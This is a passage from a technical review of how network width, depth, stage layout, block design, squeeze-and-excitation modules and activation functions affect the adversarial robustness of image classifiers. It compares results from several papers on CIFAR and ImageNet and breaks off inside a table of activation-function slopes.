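The measurements are more persuasive than the theorem. Wu and colleagues recorded the largest slope of the loss over the ten attack steps during TRADES training, and it was generally larger in wider networks. The networks were convolutional and of ordinary width, so lazy training need not be the cause. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) found that the kernel changes during adversarial training and then becomes relatively static fairly early. A fixed kernel may therefore describe the later part of training fairly well, but not the whole.

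### A theory in which width helps

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about width. They measured the average change in a network's outputs under small random perturbations, estimated from the slope at the clean image:

$$\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla_x f(x)^{\top}(x-\hat{x})\big\|_2$$

The point x̂ is drawn uniformly from a ball of radius ε around x, and the average is over images, perturbations and random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues also call this quantity perturbation stability, but a higher value means a less robust network, so "average sensitivity" is a clearer name.

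For fully connected ReLU networks in lazy training, their bound depends on how large the random starting weights are. With He initialization, whose variance of 2/m keeps the signal about equally strong from layer to layer, it is

$$\frac{\mathcal{P}(f,\varepsilon)}{\varepsilon}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\frac{H^{3}m}{d}}\;e^{-m/H^{3}}+\sqrt{\frac{o}{d}}$$

where d is the number of input values and o the number of outputs. As width m grows, the square root in the first term raises the bound at first, and then the exponential brings it down. Ignoring hidden constants, the first term peaks at m = H³/2, or 500 units for ten layers. For very wide networks only the second term remains, and it does not depend on width. Extra depth makes the bound worse under He initialization, roughly as H to the power 1.5 while the first term dominates.

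LeCun initialization uses half the variance, 1/m, which multiplies the same bound by (1/√2)^(H−2). For ten layers this factor is 1/16, but much of the apparent benefit of depth comes from a weaker signal. Each ReLU layer loses about half of the signal's energy, and smaller logits lower the average sensitivity without making any decision more robust. Zhu and colleagues note that deep networks with this initialization are hard to train.

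Experiments on MNIST tested the theory with fully connected networks of 2 to 10 layers and 16 to 16,384 units per layer. Average sensitivity rose and then fell with width, as predicted. It increased with depth under He initialization and decreased under LeCun initialization. In ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, the rise and fall with width was barely visible.

Zhu and colleagues also studied two-layer networks whose weights move far from their starting values during training, which happens when those values are extremely small. Early in training, the bound and the measured sensitivity both fell steadily as width increased. This setting is closer to a network that learns its own features, but the result does not extend to deep networks.

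### Why the two accounts differ

The two theorems are consistent. When Zhu and colleagues converted the earlier bound to their measure, with the same initialization, it grew at least as fast as √m, while their own bound levelled off. A quantity that levels off also satisfies a bound that keeps growing, so the newer theorem is tighter for wide networks.

The measures also differ. A random perturbation of a CIFAR-10 image typically has about 1/55 of the effect of an equally large one along the gradient, because the image has 3,072 dimensions and √3,072 is about 55. If the slope were constant near the image, this ratio would be the same at every width, and the two measures would mostly rise and fall together. They can diverge when the slope is much steeper elsewhere within the perturbation budget. Average sensitivity does not capture these steeper regions, which adversarial training is meant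 to prevent.

The training regime probably matters most. Zhu and colleagues used ordinary training in their experiments, and with ordinary training, width often makes the fitted function smoother. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100. The estimated Lipschitz constant rose until the networks were just large enough to fit the training set, then fell. *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023) reports the same peak on CIFAR-10. Gupta, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, tested three kinds of ordinarily trained network at ten widths, and the wider networks were more robust to both PGD and AutoAttack.

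Adversarial training requires more capacity, so a WRN-34-10 may still be on the rising side of this curve under attack, even though it is well past the peak in ordinary training. That would reconcile most of the findings, but none of these experiments tested it.

Robustness can also depend on how long the network trains, even at infinite width. For regression in the infinite-width limit, *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) proves that early stopping achieves the best possible rate for the error under attack. If the same network instead fits its training data exactly, with the smallest possible norm, that error grows without limit.

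## How to divide depth and width within a network

The width experiments above widened every stage by the same factor. A designer can also move blocks or channels between stages while keeping the total size about the same. Three studies did this with adversarial training, and all ended up with a small last stage. They differ on how to use the capacity this frees, partly because they measure size differently.

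### Parameters and computation are different budgets

A 3×3 convolution with c input and c output channels has 9c² weights. The network applies them at every position of an r by r feature map, which takes about 9c²r² multiplications. In a WideResNet, each new stage doubles c and halves r, so a block has four times as many weights as a block in the stage before but needs the same computation. For WRN-34-10, the layer sizes give these totals:

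| Stage | Resolution | Channels | Parameters (millions) | Share of parameters | Share of computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32×32 | 160 | 2.1 | 5% | 32% |
| 2 | 16×16 | 320 | 8.8 | 19% | 34% |
| 3 | 8×8 | 640 | 35.2 | 76% | 34% |

A block in the last stage has 16 times as many parameters as a block in the first, but removing it saves no more computation. If two networks have the same number of parameters, the one with the smaller last stage may therefore need far more computation.

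### Shrinking the last stage

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Hanxun Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) built 125 versions of WRN-34-10 by giving each of its three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks. They trained every network on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD adversarial training and tested it with a 20-step PGD attack. Because the networks differed in parameter count, they then compared those of similar size. Robust accuracy varied by about six points among networks with about 20 million parameters, and some of these had higher robust accuracy than networks with more than 80 million.

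The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It had 22 million parameters, half as many as WRN-34-10, which ranked 45th. The top five all had one or three blocks in the last stage. When Hanxun Huang and colleagues changed one stage at a time, removing blocks from either of the first two stages lowered robustness, while removing them from the last stage raised it. Despite having fewer parameters, the best network needs about 14% more computation than WRN-34-10, by the count above.

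Narrowing the last stage worked at least as well. With widening factors of 10, 10 and 4, the network had 17 million parameters and needed about 28% less computation than WRN-34-10. It reached 55.0% accuracy under PGD, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10. Removing the last stage lowered accuracy by about two points, so the network needs some capacity there. Hanxun Huang's team also combined their five best depth settings with their five best width settings, but none of the 25 combinations beat narrowing the last stage alone.

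They then scaled all three widening factors together:

| Widening factors | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 2 | 4.3 | 84.3% | 54.1% |
| 10, 10, 4 | 17.1 | 87.0% | 55.0% |
| 20, 20, 8 | 68.1 | 88.1% | 55.4% |

The largest of these, WRN-34-R, has 16 times as many parameters as the smallest network in the table but is only 1.3 points more robust.

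### The Lipschitz explanation

Hanxun Huang's team explain the result through the network's Lipschitz constant. For a convolutional network with random Gaussian weights, they derive an upper bound on its expected value:

$$L(f)\ \le\ \prod_{j=1}^{n}\sigma_j\Big(m_j\sqrt{W_{j-1}}+(m_j-k_j+1)\sqrt{W_j}\Big)$$

Layer j has W_j output channels, an input map m_j pixels wide, a kernel k_j pixels wide and weights with standard deviation σ_j. The bound grows with both width and depth, because more channels make each factor larger and more layers add factors.

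But in the formula, cutting any stage's channels by 60%, not just the last stage's, multiplies the factor for each layer in that stage by √0.4, or about 0.63. The bound therefore cannot explain why the same cut helps in one stage and hurts in another.

Measurements by Hanxun Huang's team support narrowing the last stage. For each test image, the team divided the change in the network's output under attack by the size of the perturbation, and then averaged these ratios. Narrowing the first stage lowered the average within that stage but not for the whole network. Narrowing the second stage lowered it for the whole network but did not improve clean accuracy, perturbation stability or robust accuracy. Narrowing the last stage lowered the average and raised stability, until the stage became too small.

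They suggest that the last stage matters most because it is closest to the output, which is plausible but untested. The measure can also fall because the logits get smaller. The rise in stability is better evidence because rescaling the logits does not affect stability.

### Equal parameters, unequal computation

Hanxun Huang's team compared their design, WRN-34-R (68.1 million parameters), with the standard WRN-34-12 (66.5 million). Under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, WRN-34-R's accuracy was 0.9 points higher with plain adversarial training, 1.6 points higher with TRADES and 0.6 points higher with a recipe that used 500,000 additional images. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with a narrower last stage was 0.7 points more accurate under a 10-step PGD attack than a standard ResNet-50 with the same total number of parameters.

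The match in parameters hid a large difference in computation. Shihua Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, trained both networks again with TRADES, together with the larger WRN-46-14, and reported the computation each needs for one image:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Computation (billion FLOPs) | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 |
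|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-12 | 66.5 | 9.6 | 51.97% | 25.47% |
| WRN-34-R | 68.1 | 19.1 | 53.23% | 26.31% |
| WRN-46-14 | 128 | 18.6 | 52.63% | 26.28% |

WRN-34-R beats WRN-34-12 by 1.3 points on CIFAR-10, but it needs twice as much computation. Against WRN-46-14, which needs about as much computation as WRN-34-R, it leads by only 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and not at all on CIFAR-100. The extra computation could therefore account for roughly half of its advantage over WRN-34-12 on CIFAR-10 and all of it on CIFAR-100. WRN-34-R still has only about half as many parameters as WRN-46-14, which matters where memory is scarce.

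### A scaling rule at fixed computation

Shihua Huang and colleagues measured the budget in FLOPs. They trained 343 networks, one for each combination of 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 9 or 11 blocks per stage, and 512 networks, one for each combination of eight possible widening factors per stage, ranging from 4 to 20. All had the WideResNet layout and were adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs.

At any given level of computation, robustness varied widely with the division between stages. The best networks had similar numbers of blocks in the first two stages and fewer in the last. They also had small widening factors in the last stage and the largest ones in the second. Averaging over the top networks at each size gave two rules:

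$$D_1:D_2:D_3=2:2:1,\qquad W_1:W_2:W_3=2:2.5:1$$

D is the number of blocks in a stage and W is its widening factor. Since the widening factors multiply base channel counts of 16, 32 and 64, the second rule gives channel counts in the ratio 1 : 2.5 : 2. The last stage is therefore slightly narrower than the second, whereas in a standard WideResNet it is twice as wide.

These rules do not settle how to trade depth against width. For that, Shihua Huang's team held the FLOPs fixed and varied the share of depth in the combined total:

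$$r_D=\frac{D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{total}}+W_{\text{total}}}$$

D_total is the number of blocks in all three stages, and W_total is the sum of the stages' widening factors. An r_D of 0.7 means that D_total and W_total are in the ratio 7:3. Robust accuracy rose steadily from r_D = 0.3 to a peak near 0.7, then fell quickly. The combined rule is called RobustScaling.

RobustResNet-A1, the smallest network designed with the rule, illustrates it. Combining the three ratios gives D₃ ≈ 2.57 × W₃. If the last stage has 7 blocks, the depths are 14, 14 and 7, and the widening factors are about 5.5, 6.8 and 2.7. The actual network uses widening factors of 5, 7 and 3, so the ratio of its total depth (35) to its total width (15) is exactly 7:3.

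WRN-A1 is a fairer test of the scaling rule than RobustResNet-A1 because it has the same depths and widening factors but uses ordinary residual blocks instead of redesigned ones. Shihua Huang's team found WRN-A1 more robust than WRN-70-16, although it has about one-fourteenth of the parameters and uses one-eighth of the computation. They attributed a gain of about 2 to 2.5 points over standard WideResNets to scaling alone. Judging by its layer sizes, WRN-A1 does about 62% of its computation in the second stage and only 6% in the last.

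The rule also describes how to enlarge a network. Computation grows in proportion to depth but with the square of width, so doubling both requires about eight times as much computation. RobustResNet-A4, which has eight times the computation of A1, has a total depth of 68 and a total width of 30, both close to double A1's.

The exact ratio is less certain than the general preference for depth. It compares a number of blocks with a widening factor, and the size of one widening unit, 16 channels in the first stage, is only a convention. The training settings may also have favoured narrow networks. Shihua Huang's team used TRADES with a weight of 6 as the default loss for every network, but Wu and colleagues found that wider networks tend to need a larger weight. Tuning the weight for each network might have moved the peak toward wider ones.

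No good theory explains the preference either. Halving a network's width allows about four times as many blocks for the same computation. In the Lipschitz bound above, this makes each factor smaller but multiplies the number of factors by about four. When the chain is long and its factors are well above 1, the bound gets much larger, which would suggest that deep, narrow networks are less robust. Shihua Huang's team present their rules as purely empirical.

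### The width-to-depth ratio on ImageNet

The 2:2:1 rule applies only to networks with three stages, while networks for ImageNet usually have four. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, therefore looked for a measure that works with any number of stages. Their width-to-depth ratio divides the number of channels in each stage by its number of blocks, then averages over all n stages except the last:

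$$\frac{1}{n-1}\Big(\frac{W_1}{D_1}+\frac{W_2}{D_2}+\dots+\frac{W_{n-1}}{D_{n-1}}\Big)$$

Each W is the number of channels in a stage's 3×3 convolutions, not a widening factor. The formula leaves out the last stage because of the earlier evidence that it should be small.

Peng and colleagues sampled networks with three to six stages, up to 60 blocks per stage and up to 1,000 channels. They kept each network near 26 million parameters, about the size of ResNet-50, and trained on ImageNet with a fast form of adversarial training. Both clean and robust accuracy tended to fall as the width-to-depth ratio rose, but training became unstable when the ratio was close to 0. Among the best 10% of networks at each of three perturbation budgets, the ranges of ratios overlapped from 7.5 to 13.5.

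ResNet-50 is far outside that range. Its first three stages have 3, 4 and 6 blocks and 64, 128 and 256 channels:

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{64}{3}+\frac{128}{4}+\frac{256}{6}\Big)=\frac{21.3+32+42.7}{3}=32$$

The redesigned version has 5, 8 and 13 blocks with 36, 72 and 140 channels, followed by a last stage with a single block:

$$\frac{1}{3}\Big(\frac{36}{5}+\frac{72}{8}+\frac{140}{13}\Big)=\frac{7.2+9+10.8}{3}\approx 9$$

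This change alone raised accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255 from 30.6% to 33.9%, and clean accuracy from 56.1% to 57.9%. These are averages over three training runs, and the differences are far larger than the spread between runs. The gains came before Peng and colleagues changed other parts of the network.

The gain may not be due to the ratio alone, because the reported parameter count doesn't match the reported depths and widths. In ResNet-50's usual blocks, the new depths and widths would give only about 8 million parameters, not the reported 25.8 million. Either the blocks also changed in some other way, or the two lists of widths count different channels.

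Networks with the same number of parameters can also differ in how much computation they need. Peng and colleagues' version of WRN-28-10 has 14, 16 and 3 blocks in its three stages, and the same 37 million parameters as the original. Judging by the layer sizes, it needs nearly twice as much computation, about 9.7 billion FLOPs instead of 5.2 billion, because most of its blocks are in the first two stages.

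### Where the rules agree

Applying both measures to the same networks shows how far the studies agree:

| Network | Blocks per stage | Widening factors | Depth share r_D | Width-to-depth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-R | 5, 5, 5 | 20, 20, 8 | 0.24 | 96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 4, 4, 4 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-10 | 5, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | 48 |
| WRN-70-16 | 11, 11, 11 | 16, 16, 16 | 0.41 | 35 |
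| WRN-28-10 as redesigned by Peng and colleagues | 14, 16, 3 | 8, 8, 8 | 0.58 | 12.6 |
| WRN-82-8 | 13, 13, 13 | 8, 8, 8 | 0.62 | 14.8 |
| WRN-A1 | 14, 14, 7 | 5, 7, 3 | 0.70 | 10.9 |

WRN-A1 came from a search on CIFAR-10 at fixed FLOPs, yet it falls in the middle of the range that Peng and colleagues found on ImageNet at a fixed parameter count. The compute-optimal WRN-82-8 is also close to that range, though its designers followed neither rule. This agreement across datasets and budgets is the best evidence for deep, narrow networks.

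WRN-34-R, at the other extreme, has the small last stage that all three studies favour but widens the first two stages instead. Its width-to-depth ratio is twice that of WRN-34-10. Shihua Huang's team found that WRN-A1 matched WRN-34-R's robustness with 3.8 times fewer parameters and FLOPs.

The ratio does not carry over directly between block types. RobustResNet-A1 follows the same rule as WRN-A1, but the 3×3 convolutions in its redesigned blocks have about twice as many channels, so its ratio is around 20. A designer who changes the block would have to find the best range again.

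### Evidence against a simple relationship

*AdvRush* (Mok, Na and colleagues, 2021) found no clear relation between robustness and width or depth across twelve designs from automated architecture search, which builds a network by repeating a small graph of operations called a cell. The measures of width and depth come from *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019). A cell's depth is the number of connections on its longest path from input to output. Its width is the total number of channels in the nodes that take input directly from earlier cells, with a deduction for nodes that also take input from others in the same cell.

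These measures describe the wiring inside a cell, not how a network divides its blocks and channels between stages. They also varied little, with depths of only 2 to 4. Five of the twelve designs had identical cell widths and depths, yet their scores on a combined measure of clean and robust accuracy ran from 59.5 to 66.0, almost the full range in the comparison. The operations inside the cells and the parameter counts differed greatly. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about the choice between deep and wide stages.

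Shihua Huang's much larger grid partly supports Mok and colleagues, since it also showed no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or total width. But these totals can hide opposite effects, because extra blocks tend to help in the first two stages and hurt in the last. In the same grid, how blocks and channels were divided between stages made a large difference to robustness at equal FLOPs.

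The later paper *Reinforced Compressive Neural Architecture Search for Versatile Adversarial Robustness* (Dingrong Wang, Sapkota and colleagues, 2024) disputes that any fixed ratio suits every case. It uses reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the depth and width of each stage for a given dataset, attack, starting network and computation budget. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, the program's choices varied with the attack and beat the fixed proportions of the RobustResNets.

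Fitting a network to a particular attack has limited value because a defender does not choose the attack. The program also learned from accuracy on only 256 images, where chance shifts a single score by two or three points. Even so, against AutoAttack, the program cut the last stage most and the first two much less.

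## Which parts of a convolutional block help

The rules for depth and width determine how many blocks each stage should have, but not what a block should contain. A designer can reorder a block's layers, split its convolutions or add a module that rescales its output, and can make similar choices for the stem.

### Changing one part at a time

To measure what a part contributes, researchers change that part alone, keep the network's size and training recipe fixed, and repeat the run with several random seeds. If robust accuracy changes by more than the spread between seeds, the part is probably responsible.

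Shihua Huang and colleagues tested parts of the convolutional block on CIFAR-10 in networks of four sizes, from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16, each trained with TRADES for 100 epochs. At the largest size, the standard deviation between runs in accuracy under 20-step PGD was up to 0.3 points, so a difference of a few tenths means little.

In *RobArch*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet, starting from ResNet-50 and keeping most variants near its 26 million parameters. *Robust Principles*, by the same lead authors, contains many of the same results, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

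The experiments used a fast form of adversarial training, with a one-step attack and only 15 epochs, to make so many runs feasible. This method sometimes causes catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack but nothing stronger. For example, a ResNet-50 with a 5×5 convolution in its stem reached 59.6% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under 10-step PGD. A collapse like this reflects the training method and is weak evidence about the design.

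*RobArch* retrained three networks with standard adversarial training to check its results from the fast method. Their accuracies under PGD were 30.4%, 36.6% and 39.9% with the fast method, and 39.7%, 45.7% and 48.2% with the standard one. The order was the same and the gaps were similar, which supports using the fast method to find large differences between designs.

### Activation order and bottlenecks

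In a post-activation block, normalization and activation follow each convolution, and the last activation acts on the sum of the block's input and its correction. A pre-activation block puts normalization and activation before each convolution, so the sum passes to the next block unchanged.

Shihua Huang's team found that pre-activation substantially improved the robustness of networks built from basic blocks, which have two 3×3 convolutions each. It made little difference to networks built from bottleneck blocks, though large ones gained slightly.

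A bottleneck block starts with a 1×1 convolution, which mixes the channels at each pixel without looking at its neighbours and reduces their number. A 3×3 convolution works on this smaller set, and another 1×1 convolution restores the original number. If the middle layer has c channels and the outer layers have 4c, as in ResNet-50, the block has

$$4c^2+9c^2+4c^2=17c^2$$

weights. A basic block with c channels has 18c². For about the same number of weights, the bottleneck block therefore carries four times as many channels along the skip connection.

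On CIFAR-10, basic blocks were more robust in small networks and bottleneck blocks in large ones. The inverted bottleneck, which widens the middle layer instead of narrowing it, was never the best. *RobArch* also found wider middle layers less robust on ImageNet. At a fixed parameter count, accuracy under PGD was about 30.5% when the middle layer had a quarter or half as many channels as the outer layers, 27.3% when it had twice as many, and 25.3% when it had four times as many.

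But this was a hard test for the inverted design. Networks that use it usually filter each channel separately in the middle layer, which needs few weights. *RobArch* used full convolutions there, which need more weights, so it had to cut the outer layers of the first stage from 256 channels to 16 to stay within the parameter budget.

### Splitting the convolution

A 3×3 convolution normally combines all its input channels. An aggregated convolution divides them into g groups and filters each group separately, which takes 1/g as many weights. The designer can then add channels without increasing the total number of weights. In *RobArch*, using two groups raised accuracy under PGD from 30.4% to 32.1%. The benefit shrank unevenly with more groups and disappeared with one group per channel.

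A hierarchical convolution also divides the channels, but it connects the groups in a chain:

$$y_i=K_i(x_i+y_{i-1})$$

Here xᵢ is the input to group i, Kᵢ is its 3×3 convolution and yᵢ is its output. Each group after the first receives the previous group's output as well as its own channels. With eight groups, some of the signal passes through many small filters within a single block, so the block acts like a deeper network and uses a wider area of the image. The groups have to run one after another, which adds a delay that FLOP counts do not measure.

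Shihua Huang's team found that bottleneck blocks with either kind of split were more robust than basic blocks across a wide range of network sizes. Aggregated convolutions made basic blocks less robust.

### The dispute over squeeze-and-excitation

*Squeeze-and-Excitation Networks* (2017) introduced a small module, called SE, that rescales each channel according to the content of the whole image. It improved many networks under ordinary training and was the basis of that year's winning entry in the ImageNet competition. The module first averages each of its C channels over the image, which gives a list z of C numbers. Two small layers then turn z into a scale for each channel:

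$$s=\sigma\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1z)\big),\qquad \tilde u_c=s_c\,u_c$$

The matrix W₁ reduces the C numbers to C/r, and W₂ expands them back to C. The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1, and the module multiplies each channel u_c by its scale s_c. The reduction ratio r sets how much information the scales can depend on. The module adds 2C²/r weights.

On CIFAR-10, Shihua Huang's team added SE with r = 16 to their largest bottleneck network. The network gained 31 million parameters, but its accuracy under PGD fell from 57.5% to 56.9%. The team also tried SE directly after the 3×3 convolution, on the skip connection and before the block's other layers. These placements lowered accuracy under PGD by 0.2 to 0.5 points, which is close to the noise. Placing SE before the other layers slightly improved accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

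They suspected that SE suppresses or amplifies some channels too strongly. Their remedy, residual SE, adds a skip connection around the module:

$$\tilde u_c=u_c+s_c\,u_c=(1+s_c)\,u_c$$

Residual SE multiplies each channel by a scale between 1 and 2, so it cannot switch off a channel or amplify one more than twice as much as another. At reduction ratios of 16, 32 and 64, it raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.5 points under PGD and by 0.5 to 1.0 points under the Carlini–Wagner attack.

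Peng and colleagues got a different result on ImageNet. Plain SE with r = 4, placed after the 3×3 convolution, raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 under PGD from 30.6% to 32.6%, though the network with SE had 8% more parameters. When they narrowed a later version to offset the parameters SE adds, the module still added 1.5 points.

They suspected that the reduction ratio explained the conflict, so they tested six ratios on CIFAR-10 with WRN-22-10:

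| Reduction ratio r | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| No SE | 83.82% | 48.38% | 52.64% |
| 2 | 86.95% | 49.14% | 53.48% |
| 4 | 86.75% | 49.13% | 53.52% |
| 8 | 86.48% | 49.11% | 53.39% |
| 16 | 84.97% | 48.89% | 53.04% |
| 32 | 83.61% | 48.20% | 52.24% |
| 64 | 82.90% | 47.44% | 51.43% |

Extra parameters do not explain this pattern. Going from r = 2 to r = 8 removes three-quarters of the module's weights but barely reduces robustness, while at r = 64 the network does worse than it does without the module. The first stage has 160 channels, so at r = 64 only two or three numbers determine all 160 scales.

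The ratio cannot fully explain the conflicting results, because plain SE at r = 16 helped slightly in this test and hurt in the earlier one. The two experiments also differed in block type and model size (roughly 27 and 265 million parameters). They appear to have differed in training method too, since the baseline in the table matches Peng and colleagues' result for plain adversarial training, whereas Shihua Huang's team used TRADES. Any of these differences could have reversed a half-point effect.

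Peng and colleagues conclude that residual SE is unnecessary, but they tested only the plain module. Neither study compares plain SE at r = 4 with residual SE in the same network.

The ImageNet evidence is also incomplete, because neither study shows that SE by itself helps under full training. Peng and colleagues measured gains from SE alone with the 15-epoch method, but under full training they tested it only in combination with other changes. A small ratio is still a sensible default.

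*Robust Experts* (2025) goes further than SE in adapting the network to each image. It replaces single layers or whole blocks with several alternatives, called experts, and a gating network chooses which to use. Under adversarial training, replacing whole blocks gave more consistent gains than replacing single layers. The tests used PGD and AutoPGD, which both follow gradients. Switching between experts can make gradients misleading, so an adaptive attack would be a stronger test.

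### The combined block on CIFAR-10

Shihua Huang's team combined these changes into one design, RobustResBlock. It is a pre-activation bottleneck with four parallel groups, eight hierarchical groups and residual SE at r = 64. They built it up step by step in a network with the layout of WRN-70-16:

| Block | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Carlini–Wagner, CIFAR-10 | PGD, CIFAR-100 |
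|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 267 | 85.51% | 56.78% | 54.52% | 29.76% |
| Bottleneck | 265 | 85.47% | 57.49% | 55.07% | 32.08% |
| + parallel groups | 265 | 85.47% | 57.50% | 55.53% | 31.63% |
| + hierarchical groups | 262 | 86.29% | 59.48% | 56.94% | 33.46% |
| + residual SE | 270 | 86.55% | 60.48% | 57.78% | 33.88% |

The basic block in the first row already uses pre-activation, so none of the 3.7-point gain on CIFAR-10 comes from reordering the layers. Hierarchical groups account for 2.0 of those points, with slightly fewer parameters. Parallel groups give no measurable gain under PGD. On CIFAR-100, the largest gain comes from the bottleneck.

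How much each change helps also depends on what is already in the block. Residual SE at r = 64 added 1.0 point here but only 0.3 points to the plain bottleneck.

The gains from the new block also overlap with those from the depth and width rules. Shihua Huang's team estimates that the block alone adds about 3 points of AutoAttack accuracy over standard WideResNets, the scaling rule alone about 2.5, and the two together about 3.5. RobustResNet-A4, which uses both, reached 56.3% with 147 million parameters, compared with 52.8% for WRN-70-16 at about the same computation.

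### Kernel size

A larger kernel lets each convolution see more of the image, but a 7×7 kernel has more than five times as many weights as a 3×3 one. Shihua Huang's team tried all 64 ways of assigning 3×3, 5×5, 7×7 or 9×9 kernels to the three stages and found no general benefit from larger ones. Larger kernels began to help when the team enlarged the images to 128×128 pixels, but the networks were less robust on the enlarged images than on the originals.

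In *RobArch*'s ImageNet tests, larger kernels improved robustness less than extra width or depth did at the same parameter count. Accuracy under PGD first rose from 30.4% to 32.8% with 5×5 kernels and 34.7% with 7×7, but the parameter count also rose, from 26 million to 46 million and 76 million. When *RobArch* enlarged its final 26-million-parameter design to 46 million, accuracy reached 41.0% with 5×5 kernels, 41.4% with extra width and 42.1% with extra depth. With 7×7 kernels and 104 million parameters, it reached 40.7%, less than any of the three 46-million-parameter networks.

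Dilation leaves gaps between the pixels a filter samples, so the filter covers a wider area without extra weights. It lowered accuracy under PGD to 28.4% with a spacing of two pixels and 28.0% with three. *RobArch* suggests that covering a wider area gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. But hierarchical convolutions also cover a wider area and made networks more robust, so that can't be a general rule, and the gaps themselves may be the problem.

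### The stem

ImageNet networks shrink the image early to save computation. The stem of ResNet-50 applies a 7×7 convolution at every second pixel (a stride of 2), then halves the resolution again with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The first stage therefore receives a 56×56 grid from a 224×224 image. Vision transformers and some newer convolutional networks use a "patchify" stem, which splits the image into patches that do not overlap.

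Peng and colleagues tested alternatives in ResNet-50, with the fast training method:

| Stem | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| Postponed downsampling | 57.08% | 33.08% |
| 4×4 patches, stride 4 (no overlap) | 55.40% | 31.68% |
| 4×4 patches, stride 3 | 55.75% | 32.41% |
| 4×4 patches, stride 2 | 56.58% | 32.83% |
| 4×4 patches, stride 1 | 56.72% | 33.20% |
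| 2×2 patches, stride 2 (no overlap) | 56.38% | 31.91% |
| Standard, 32 channels instead of 64 | 55.89% | 29.73% |
| Standard, 96 channels instead of 64 | 57.29% | 32.06% |

Postponed downsampling removes the max-pooling and halves the resolution in the first block of the first stage instead. When *RobArch* removed the pooling without moving the downsampling elsewhere, accuracy under PGD was almost as high, at 32.9%, so most of the benefit seems to come from processing the image at a higher resolution.

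The results for 4×4 patches agree, since robustness rose each time the stride fell and the overlap grew. But a smaller stride changes both the overlap and the resolution, so these tests cannot separate their effects. A smaller stride also takes more computation, since the convolution runs at 16 times as many positions at stride 1 as at stride 4.

Widening the stem to 96 channels is cheaper. It added 1.5 points under PGD for about 10,000 extra parameters.

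### Rebuilding ResNet-50 in steps

Peng and colleagues then applied their changes to ResNet-50 one after another. They trained each version three times and evaluated each of those networks three times:

| Version | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 10-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.7 | 56.05% | 30.59% |
| + new depths and widths | 25.8 | 57.85% | 33.87% |
| + postponed downsampling and 96-channel stem | 25.9 | 58.00% | 34.90% |
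| + SE, r = 4 | 26.2 | 60.22% | 36.43% |
| + SiLU (a smooth activation function) instead of ReLU | 26.2 | 62.02% | 39.65% |

The standard deviations under PGD are at most about 0.3 points, so every step is a real gain in robustness under this recipe. The stem's 0.15-point gain in clean accuracy is within the noise. The stem and SE together account for 2.6 of the 9.1 points gained under PGD, and the rest comes from the new depths and widths and from SiLU.

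The two stem changes added 2.5 and 1.5 points when made separately in the original ResNet-50, but only 1.0 point when made together in the reshaped network. Reshaping had already moved blocks into the earlier, higher-resolution stages, which may provide some of the same benefit. In *RobArch*, three changes to the channel widths and groups each improved ResNet-50's accuracy under PGD, to between 31.3% and 32.1%, but all three together gave 31.0%, less than any one of them alone.

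Reshaping takes more computation, as does the redesigned WRN-28-10. The first step in *RobArch* kept ResNet-50's channel counts but rearranged its blocks and increased their number from 16 to 27. The blocks then take roughly 1.7 times as much computation, which may account for some of the gain.

With standard adversarial training, the rebuilt network reached 44.1% accuracy under AutoAttack and 70.2% clean accuracy, compared with 35.0% and 63.9% for ResNet-50. *RobArch* reports the same figures for its final network, although that design also splits its convolutions into two groups and omits the first normalization layer in each block. The two papers probably describe a single set of measurements.

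## Smooth activation functions

An activation function transforms each number in a layer's output separately. Without one, a stack of convolutions would be a single linear function. Most convolutional networks use ReLU, and Peng and colleagues replaced it with the smooth function SiLU as the last step in rebuilding ResNet-50. In other experiments, the same replacement has raised robust accuracy by as much as nine points or lowered it by four.

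### Four functions and their slopes

The functions that researchers compare most often are

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=\max(0,x),\qquad \mathrm{Softplus}(x)=\ln(1+e^{x})$$

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x)=x\,\Phi(x),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(x)=x\,\sigma(x)$$

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. SiLU is also known as Swish. Far from zero, the three smooth functions behave almost like ReLU. Near zero, their slopes change gradually:

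| Function | Slope at −1 | at −0.1 | at 0 | at 0.1 | at 1 | Largest second derivative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | undefined | 1 | 1 | infinite |
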